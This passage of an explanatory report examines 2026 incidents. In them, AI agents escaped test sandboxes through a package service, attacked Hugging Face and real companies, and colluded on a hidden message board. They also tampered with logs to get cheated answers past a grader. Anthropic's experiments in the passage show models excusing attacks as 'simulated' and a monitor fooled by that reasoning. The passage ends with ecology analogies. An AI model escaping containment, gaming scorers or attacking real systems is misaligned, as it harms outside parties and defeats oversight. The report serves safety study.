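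The testers also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. Like the users who forget to mention a constraint, they relied on the agents to follow an unstated rule, and no earlier test had shown that the agents lacked it. AISI said in August that it could not yet be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

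### Agents that broke out

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a flag. Their sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, had no open internet connection but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

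Agents were breaking out well before the attack on Hugging Face. During a training run in May, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet through the service. By early July, the agents' activity had crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its tests, but the agents found new ways through. They then searched outside companies' systems for ExploitGym solutions. They entered a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and on 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they reached a user's account on another, unnamed service.

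Many of the agents already had the flags they were looking for. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators found that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. The agents then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheated answers, sometimes by tampering with logs.

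The agents made this effort because they had read ExploitGym's published paper and code. The published grader checks that the agent has the right flag and that it obtained the flag through the intended flaw, so most of the agents believed a stolen flag would not be enough. But OpenAI used its own version, which skipped the second check. For many agents, days of work on the Hugging Face attack did not improve their scores.

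A flawed objective explains why the agents stole flags. They kept working after they had satisfied the objective actually in use because they had mistaken the published grader for the one that would score them. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when it took a real company for the fictional one with the same name. In both cases, the agent found the public one of two things that shared a name.

However, the agents seem to have known where they were. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." Others saw what the group was doing and refused to join. No false statement in the prompt explains the first agent's decision, because that agent had correctly identified the target and noticed the problem with attacking it.

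Unsolvable tasks also played a part in this incident. There were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they had set up. OpenAI also found that agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning mainly drove the incident.

### The dispute over cause

In July, Anthropic judged its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it said the distinction is not perfectly sharp. The models had concluded from their prompts, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view, that the systems they found were simulated. No model pursued a goal of its own, and the most recent of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic also noted that its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's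 exploited a new vulnerability to get out.

Belief in a simulation never explained what Opus 4.7 did. The July report recorded that the model recognised in all four runs that the company's system was real, and carried on. Nor does that belief explain what the early Opus 4.6 did, since Anthropic found that none of that model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. It can therefore explain at most two of the four incidents. The Opus models relied on a different false belief, that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. Anthropic had encouraged the belief in a simulation by saying in its prompts that there was no internet connection, but it had not suggested that real companies were taking part.

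By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had relied only on what the models wrote. It now identified two forms of misalignment. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

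Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When researchers re-ran it from points in the transcript, stronger signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. The internal research model usually carried on when they replayed the moment at which it had decided to stop. That made its decision look less reassuring than it had in July, when Anthropic saw the model's behaviour as consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately.

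In its revised assessment, Anthropic still regarded the configuration error as the proximate cause and still found that the models had only tried to solve their exercises. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The two assessments can both be right about what would have prevented the incidents. A closed connection would have prevented all four. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably also have kept Claude off the internet. A more cautious model would have done no harm even with the connection open. The disagreement matters mainly for predicting future harm. If the open connection fully explains the incidents, closing it solves the problem and there is little reason to worry about the same model elsewhere. But if the model's own tendencies contributed, they may cause harm in settings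 unrelated to this error.

The British case is the most informative on this point because the agents were allowed to use the internet, so a false statement about the connection cannot explain what they did. The models also behaved differently under broadly similar conditions, with unsanctioned actions in 21% of Mythos 5's runs, 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of the other models'. The comparison is imperfect because the runs used two different simulated networks and only some of the prompts were faulty. Still, so large a gap is hard to explain unless Mythos 5 was more inclined to act this way.

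A later investigation by the British institute is consistent with this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated versions of the original exercise. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

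UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats alignment as one cause alongside weak security, and argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The model still has that tendency, but it is unsafe to assume that the rates in these exercises apply elsewhere.

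The evidence best supports the view that each explanation is partly right. In the terms biologists use for invasions, the misconfiguration explains the transport of the Claude agents into a new setting, but most of the impact depended on what each model did once it arrived.

### Looking for the cause in training

OpenAI found a fairly direct link between the models' tendencies and their training. During a training run that contributed to its internal model, complex forms of cheating became more common, including searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a software package broke into its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

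Soon after the incident, an outside expert also attributed it to reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways. He told Fortune (2026) that models often take the easiest route despite the rules they are given. According to the article, METR had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not assess the model's abilities with confidence.

Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now regrets releasing a version trained without a set of impossible tasks. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle prevented success, and the model earned reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had developed early versions of them before the release, but some weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment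 tests, but staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

Anthropic later returned to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained it with a wider range of alignment tasks. In a set of simulated scenarios scored from 1 to 10 for severity of bias, with 10 the most severe, the median score was 6 for the checkpoint, 4 for the released model and 2 for the new version. Anthropic concluded that removing the tasks had probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. However, the version it originally chose to release had also been trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The omitted tasks are therefore a likely contributor, but the size of their effect on the actual incidents is uncertain.

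Another possible influence is that models do much of their training in simulations. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying its surroundings were simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card. The model was correct that the card wasn't real. Anthropic suggests that such training may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

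This would be another case in which training does not distinguish between two kinds of model. If every training environment is a simulation, a model that excuses harmful acts because they are simulated can behave the same as one that excuses them whether or not they are. But the excuse became less common during Mythos 5's training, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. The comparison with the green door is therefore weaker, since the door led to a reward every time.

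### Outside review

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. The main exception is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of OpenAI's incident. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, a Redwood employee on contract to METR, spent six days between them at OpenAI's offices. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so they examined the attack on Hugging Face more closely than the earlier break-outs in training. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

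The study confirmed that agents in separate sandboxes had co-operated without permission, and found that about 1,200 of them had used the message board. It also gave the scorer a larger part in the account, because the agents had spent days trying to make cheated answers pass, in addition to looking for answers.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for a longer investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and could speak to employees, and Anthropic would let them share confidential information. The British institute also planned a METR review. Irregular, which built the exercises in the Claude incidents, was conducting its own investigation and intended to publish a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

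Some critics want outside investigators to have more access. *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, a commentary from the University of Surrey, argues that developers are building systems that are poorly understood in theory and practice. It welcomes Anthropic's call for a co-ordinated slowdown but says there should be independent scrutiny of training in return. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Transcripts alone would not have revealed that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 without the tasks that reward stopping.

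## How an agent judges which setting it is in

An agent that reaches a new setting can go wrong in three ways. It may overlook the evidence that its surroundings have changed, notice the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion, or reach the right conclusion and carry on anyway. A malicious package on PyPI does the same damage in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer evidence helps an agent that missed the change but does little for one that already suspects it.

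In September 2026, Anthropic published experiments that help to separate these steps. Most used *resampling*, in which researchers re-run a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, often after editing the evidence before that point. If one edit changes what the model does, the edited item probably mattered to its decision. In re-runs longer than one turn, another Claude model simulates the replies from outside computers. A further model then classifies the result.

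The method has several weaknesses. Edits and made-up replies cannot reproduce the original environment exactly. A re-run starts with everything the model had already done, so the model may continue harmful behaviour just because it is in the transcript. The classifiers can be wrong, and Anthropic could not check all their decisions by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated classifier affects both sides of a comparison.

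### Noticing the evidence

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action. To test whether the model could recognise signs of a real system, Anthropic showed each output from the run to a separate instance of it, without the preceding transcript, and asked whether the output suggested a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It attributed the output to the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address the question for the other 27%.

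So the model could interpret the evidence, but it did so differently in context. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the original model's prompt had stated that there was no internet access, and the separate instances had not seen that prompt. The separate instances were also asked the question directly, while the original model had to raise it itself.

However, enough evidence should outweigh a false statement in a prompt. Suppose an agent starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign it meets is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance that the internet is real is about 9% after one sign, 50% after two and 91% after three, so the agent can reasonably dismiss the first sign but not the third.

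This calculation treats the signs as independent, but Mythos 5's reasoning made them dependent. After finding real web domains, it wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. If a simulation can be as realistic as it needs to be, no realistic detail is evidence against it. Only a test whose result a simulation could not easily fake could provide such evidence, and Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically.

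### Drawing the conclusion

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, at around action 70, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure was around 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

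The model had gathered more evidence of a real internet by then, so the evidence does not explain the fall. Anthropic attributes the fall to the model's commitment to a plan, which biased how it interpreted what came later. Another influence was *compaction*, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. The answers fell to nearly zero after the first compaction, but rose to about 40% after the second before settling at about 30%. The model's statements about its surroundings therefore seem to have depended partly on how its history was worded.

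When Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the acknowledgment and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The researchers pointed out that it had also said it would not attack a real target. It then called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

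Even a 5% chance that the target was real should have been enough to stop the agent from attacking. Suppose a successful attack gains 1 point if the target is simulated and loses 100 if it is real. At a 5% chance of a real target, the attack loses about 4 points on average, and it breaks even only when the chance is about 1%. An agent therefore does not always have to settle which setting it is in. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes similar advice from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says that a model that suspects a test would still be "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

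### Acting on it

To test the last step, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from two points before it committed to the plan. At action 58 it was exploring the infrastructure it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to choose the PyPI route. The researchers edited the preceding output to suggest either a real system or a fake one, for example by changing the security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns.

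At action 67, signs of a real system led the model to write that its target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of re-runs, and editing the evidence had no significant effect. In one re-run, the model wrote that the registry looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

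Better evidence therefore changed what the model wrote but not what it did. The researchers then tried a stronger intervention, adding a line that stated outright that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. The model never again uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of re-runs it searched for a simulated way to upload it instead. Looking for a simulated registry harms nobody, but a model that has already mistaken a real registry for a simulated one could easily do so again.

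In these results, Mythos 5 continued when it thought the setting might be real and stopped when it concluded the setting was real, which suggests that it treated uncertainty as permission to continue.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the hosts, services and accounts named in its task were in scope, without addressing what was real. Without the reminder, the model never stopped in these re-runs. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped at once in 90% of them. This fell to 55% with one turn in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

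The drop may reflect how the transcript was edited rather than instructions wearing off within three turns. The turns between the reminder and the action apparently came from the original run, which had no reminder. The edited transcript would then show a model that had read the rule and ignored it three times, and a model continuing that transcript may keep to the pattern. A statement of scope at the start of the task might have prevented those turns. The practical lesson is therefore narrower, that once an agent has begun to act wrongly, a reminder works best immediately before the next step.

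### Two models that went wrong elsewhere

When researchers interrupted Opus 4.7 during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had authorisation. Asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and about 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

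Anthropic re-ran this model with different kinds of evidence. The table shows how often it did something to the company's system under each condition.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
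| Note to the model forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while proof that the company was real made almost none because the model already treated it as real. Without prompting, though, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs.

The internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) testing whether its internet was real, and found evidence on both sides. For example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. A separate instance, shown each piece of evidence alone, classified 66% of the pieces as pointing to the real internet. The original model classified only 31% that way, with 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. It wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, and reached the same conclusion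 in 75% of replays.

This model's conclusion about whether its target was real affected what it did. When the researchers replayed the moment at which it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Mythos 5, by contrast, often carried on after writing that its target might be real.

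A 5.5% chance of stopping could still prevent a lot of harm if the model got many independent chances. Over ten such stretches, or 100 actions, it would stop about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning carries over from one stretch to the next, a model that continues once may continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

The agent also kept trying to finish the task after correctly concluding that it was on the real internet. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, in every re-run it left the real targets alone but began looking for simulated ones. Adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed worked better. The agent then ended the task every time, within four turns of losing its target.

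### What a model says it believes

This evidence is not enough to conclude that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic roughly claimed in July that it did, and later regretted saying so. A model's written reasoning may omit some of what influenced its answer, and its replies depend on the wording of the questions. Mythos 5's belief about the internet should not depend on who reads its answer, yet it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read.

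The research model's answers were also a poor guide to its actions. Researchers asked it 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it answered no 225 times. In 210 of those cases, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or after narrowing its plan. Opus 4.7 said that it had authorisation, but when researchers asked who had granted it, it conceded every time that it had none. That concession may not reveal what it had believed earlier either, because the question strongly hinted at the answer.

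Anthropic also looked for signs of belief inside the models. One tool translates a model's internal activity into a written description. Researchers applied it at 234 points where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated. At 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated a real environment, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The tool sometimes generates false information, and Anthropic regards this evidence as weak. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

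The same behaviour could come from a sincere belief reached through biased reasoning, from an excuse that the model did not rely on, or from a process that never settled whether the situation was real. The experiments are evidence against a simple honest mistake, but they do not show which of these three explanations is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the British incident, recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the situation is described as simulated in the model's reasoning.

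Relying on a model's stated beliefs can also weaken oversight. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that checks transcripts after the fact for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Asking for help

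An agent can ask which setting it is in before it acts, and the experiments with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 show that one plain sentence can change what it does next. A toad brought to Australia has no way to ask. Selection may eventually change a species that keeps making a fatal mistake, but only after many animals have made it. People therefore have a remedy for misplaced agents that they lack for misplaced species, provided the agent recognises when to ask.

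The computer scientist Benjamin Plaut has built a research programme on this idea. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, he argues that agents will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, and that the training will not always make clear what to do in them. For example, a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop cannot tell whether it may break a vase it finds there. People cannot watch every agent all the time, so he wants agents to detect unfamiliar situations, ask what to do, and act cautiously until they get an answer.

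The hard part for an agent is detecting that its setting has changed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, the game in which an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end later runs past a coin placed elsewhere. They let the agent ask a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, for its next action. The first agent asked whenever it was unusually unsure what to do, according to one of five measures.

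Asking improved the agent's results under every measure. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall, and rarely when it came across the coin, the one thing that had changed. The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in training. The detector did better when it examined the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image, but even then it only roughly matched asking at random moments. Asking at random moments clearly worked better than using any of the five measures of uncertainty.

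To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels themselves, to learn when asking for help was worthwhile. The one that received the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of the time, against 13.4% when it was absent) and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent did not represent the coin, which it had not needed to do in training because running right was enough. A detector that relies on such an agent's representation cannot detect a misplaced coin.

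Plaut reports a follow-up in which the helper takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The more sophisticated detectors again failed to beat random asking, which here meant deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple rules did beat it. Under the first, the agent asks when it gives a low probability to its preferred action. Under the second, it asks with the same small probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that has missed the coin is still in the level long after a successful one would have finished, so it gets more chances to ask.

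Asking for help after a long failure makes sense in CoinRun because standing at the wrong wall does no damage. It might also have helped Opus 4.7, which had failed for a long time on its intended target before it touched the real company, although nobody was available to answer. It would not have helped in the PocketOS case if the agent deleted the production database early in its work. Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, which would test whether a method gets the agent to ask in time.

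An agent can quit when no helper is available. Plaut describes an experiment with 12 language models on 144 tasks that involve using software tools. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the agents that they were free to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them that they *must* quit if they could not rule out negative consequences, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not include a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so permission to quit may not explain all of the improvement. The research model's behaviour when Anthropic gave it an approved way to end the task suggests that this permission had some effect.

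### A guarantee and what it assumes

Plaut and his colleagues have also proved that asking for help can work under certain conditions. They start with an agent that has two possible actions, one leading to a permanently good outcome and the other to a permanently bad one. The agent cannot learn by trial and error, because it cannot recover from choosing wrongly. Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable.

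Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption. Let μₜ be the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all T steps safely is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Because the chances of staying safe at each step multiply, an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. At any step the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

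Their first result is discouraging. In the worst case, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate for ever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. To do better, the agent needs the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that standard methods can learn. It also needs what the paper calls *local generalization*, which means that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones:

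|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here x is the present situation, x′ is an earlier one, and m(x) is what the mentor would do in x. The left side is the change in safety from reusing the mentor's earlier action instead of getting fresh advice. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the old advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step by at most one percentage point. If the situations are far apart, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the agent should ask the mentor.

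Under these assumptions, the paper gives an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments that an agent's own actions can change irreversibly, with no resets. There, the average regret per step, measured in reward, and the rate of asking both approach zero.

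The agent ends up only about as safe as its mentor. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, which Plaut suggests may be the most important limitation. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, a requirement he calls unrealistic.

The Opus 4.7 case shows how much depends on that measure of distance. The real company's name was almost identical to the fictional one's, so an agent that measured distance by name would have reused its permission to attack. A suitable measure would have to put the two companies far apart because they had different owners and only one had agreed to be a target. Similarly, moving the coin changes only a few pixels but reverses which way the agent should go. The theorem assumes that someone has already found a measure of similarity that reflects what matters, so it does not solve the problem of recognising a new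 setting.

An agent must also be willing to ask. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty, and he intends his approach as part of training, not to catch such an agent later. A rule that made Mythos 5 ask whenever it reported at least a 5% chance of a real target would have failed once the model lowered its estimate from 5% to 2%. Its training penalty for unnecessary questions may have made the problem worse, because the model had to judge which questions were unnecessary, and it was badly wrong about how sure it could be.

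## Missing restraints and unprepared recipients

The damage a misplaced agent does depends on both its judgement and what it encounters in its new environment. The cane toad shows the effect of the environment more clearly because judgement plays no part. The toad's poison worked the same way in Queensland as in South America, but different animals tried to eat it.

### The toad in Queensland

In 1935, Australian sugar growers brought about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young in Queensland to eat beetles whose larvae destroy sugar cane roots. But the larvae live underground, and the adults fly and feed on leaves, so a toad hunting on the ground seldom meets either. The toads lived on other prey and have since spread over more than 1.2 million square kilometres.

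Cane toads' poison contains bufodienolides, chemicals that block the pump that moves sodium out of animal cells and potassium in. The heart needs this pump to beat regularly. A tiny genetic change can make an animal highly resistant. *Choose your meals carefully* (Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine, 2020) reports that many groups of predators in the toad's native range have this resistance but that Australian monitor lizards do not. Australia has no native toads, so resistance would have given a lizard no advantage before cane toads were introduced in 1935.

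Many of the lizards also did not avoid toads. At 41 sites, the researchers offered wild monitors the leg of a road-killed toad alongside harmless food such as chicken necks or sardines. Where toads had not yet arrived, 60% of the lizards ate the leg. None did where toads were present, whether the toads had arrived five years earlier or more than eighty. A monitor can learn to avoid toads from one bout of nausea if its first toad is too small to kill it. But the trials compared different places instead of following individual lizards, so the caution could also be partly inherited from the lizards that survived.

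### Why one lizard collapsed and another did not

Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, compared how two large monitor lizards fared at 45 sites. Twenty-four sites lay across the tropical north, where the yellow-spotted monitor lives, and 21 along the east coast, where the lace monitor lives. Some sites had no toads, while others had been occupied by them for up to 80 years. One observer searched each site three times a day for five days, and cameras at bait stations recorded more animals.

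Yellow-spotted monitors were common where toads had not arrived and scarce at most sites with toads, even decades after the toads arrived. Lace monitors were about as common with toads as without, apart from a puzzling dip at sites that toads had occupied for an intermediate time. The time since toads arrived had an importance score of 0.96 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for predicting counts of yellow-spotted monitors, and 0.43 for lace monitors.

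There is good evidence that the toads caused the collapse, although the sites could differ in other ways. Biologists who followed yellow-spotted monitors through the toads' arrival recorded declines of more than 90%, and lizards they had trained to avoid toads survived better.

Pettit and colleagues suggest that the two species fared so differently because yellow-spotted monitors meet toads more often. They hunt beside water, where toads also gather, especially late in the dry season when the pools shrink. Lace monitors live in forest, often far from water, and find some of their food in trees, which toads rarely climb. Lace monitors may also learn faster. In separate experiments, every inexperienced yellow-spotted monitor ate a second toad when offered one, and no lace monitor did. Toad numbers and the lizards' first reaction don't explain the difference, because toads were about as numerous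 on the east coast as in the tropics, and inexperienced lizards of both species ate the toad leg equally often.

The researchers also point to a shortage of other food. They counted an average of 1.7 small mammals per survey on the east coast but only 0.14 in the tropics, where cats, farming and changed patterns of fire have probably reduced them. Yellow-spotted monitors have survived at a few places with plenty of food, including a fish farm and beaches where turtles lay eggs. However, they were also common at toad-free sites where the survey found few small mammals, so scarce prey alone does not seem to cause a collapse. The scarcity may matter mainly because it leaves the lizards with little to eat except toads.

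The result for lace monitors also needs some caution. Haubrock and colleagues warn that the absence of a "significant" effect does not mean there was no impact. The east-coast searches centred on campsites, where food scraps attract lizards from the surrounding forest, so newcomers could have replaced the lizards that toads had killed.

### Escaping old enemies

A new setting can also lack something that used to hold an organism back. According to the *enemy release hypothesis*, introduced species often flourish because they have left their parasites and predators behind. A small founding group may happen to carry few parasites. Parasites that do arrive can still die out, because many cannot persist when their hosts are too sparse.

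Mitchell and Power (2003), in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, tested this by comparing the fungi and viruses that infect European plants at home with those that infect the same species in the United States. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) report in their summary of the study that 473 introduced plant species had escaped more than 90% of their native fungal and viral pathogens. That figure is at the high end, but introduced plants generally escaped over half of their native parasites across the published studies Torchin and Mitchell found. Mitchell and Power also found that people more often reported a plant as a harmful weed if it had escaped more of its pathogens.

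Counting the enemies a plant left behind does not show whether they kept it scarce. Ecologists have often found that animals that eat a wild plant have little effect on its numbers, and few have measured how enemies affect the same plant in both its native and introduced ranges. Australia's prickly pears are more direct evidence, because their numbers collapsed after people released insects that ate them. But one of those insects, the cactus moth, had evolved on other prickly pear species, so its success shows that an enemy can control the weed, not that the weed spread because it had lost an enemy.

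Release from enemies also wears off over time, though a weed can do a great deal of damage before it does. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010) studied 124 plant species in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges* and found six times more pathogens on those introduced 400 years ago than on those introduced 40 years ago.

### Chemicals that the neighbours have never met

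Some invasive plants may harm their new neighbours with chemicals that their old neighbours had evolved to tolerate. *Invasive plants versus their new and old neighbors* (Callaway and Aschehoug, 2000) reports an experiment with diffuse knapweed, a Eurasian plant that is a serious weed in North America. The knapweed harmed North American grasses much more than closely related grasses from its native communities, apparently because of chemicals released by its roots. Escape from enemies cannot easily explain this difference, because the same knapweed competed with both sets of grasses.

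In *The relative importance of allelopathy in interference*, Ridenour and Callaway estimated how much such chemicals matter for spotted knapweed, a related species that infests more than five million acres of North America. They grew it in sand with a native grass and added activated carbon, which soaks up many organic chemicals, to some of the pots. The grass grew 85% larger with the carbon than without it. But the knapweed still outperformed the grass, so ordinary competition for resources must also play a large part.

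Pots of sand may exaggerate the effect, because they lack much of the microbial life that might break the chemicals down in a field. Researchers have also often found little catechin, the chemical they most often suspected, in field soil. The knapweed itself may also have changed since it arrived in North America. *Novel weapons and invasion* (2009) notes evidence that invaders evolve and that their neighbours are inexperienced with them, but adds that nobody had compared the importance of the two in a single species. The experiments are good evidence that unfamiliar chemicals contribute to this invasion, but not that they are its main cause.

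### Failing to recognise a danger

*Naivety* is the failure of native species to recognise or resist a newcomer unlike anything they evolved with. The usual example is Guam, where the brown tree snake probably arrived in military cargo soon after the Second World War. Guam's only native snake was a tiny burrower, so the island's birds had not evolved with a snake that climbs trees at night. Within about forty years, the tree snake had eliminated most of the native forest birds. But it also had few predators on Guam, and introduced lizards kept it fed when birds became scarce, so it is unclear from the extinctions how much of the damage naivety caused.

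Prey may fail to recognise a predator because it does not smell like one. Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017), in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, tested this in Australia, where native mammals evolved with marsupial predators such as quolls and Tasmanian devils. Dogs, foxes and cats are placental mammals, whose ancestors separated from those of marsupials about 160 million years ago. The researchers analysed the chemicals given off by urine, droppings and bedding from four kinds of placental predator and three kinds of marsupial.

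The two groups differed in all three materials. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the separation between them was 0.54 for urine, 0.37 for droppings and 0.24 for bedding. No single compound accounted for more than 2.6% of the difference between any two groups, so an animal would have to recognise a whole mixture.

This makes unfamiliar smells a plausible cause of naivety, but the researchers tested no prey. Bush rats do not avoid dog droppings, and an unfamiliar smell seems unlikely to fully explain this. Dingoes have lived in Australia for about 4,000 years, and the researchers could not distinguish dingo droppings from dog droppings. An animal's response also depends on how harmful it is to ignore a real predator compared with fleeing from something harmless.

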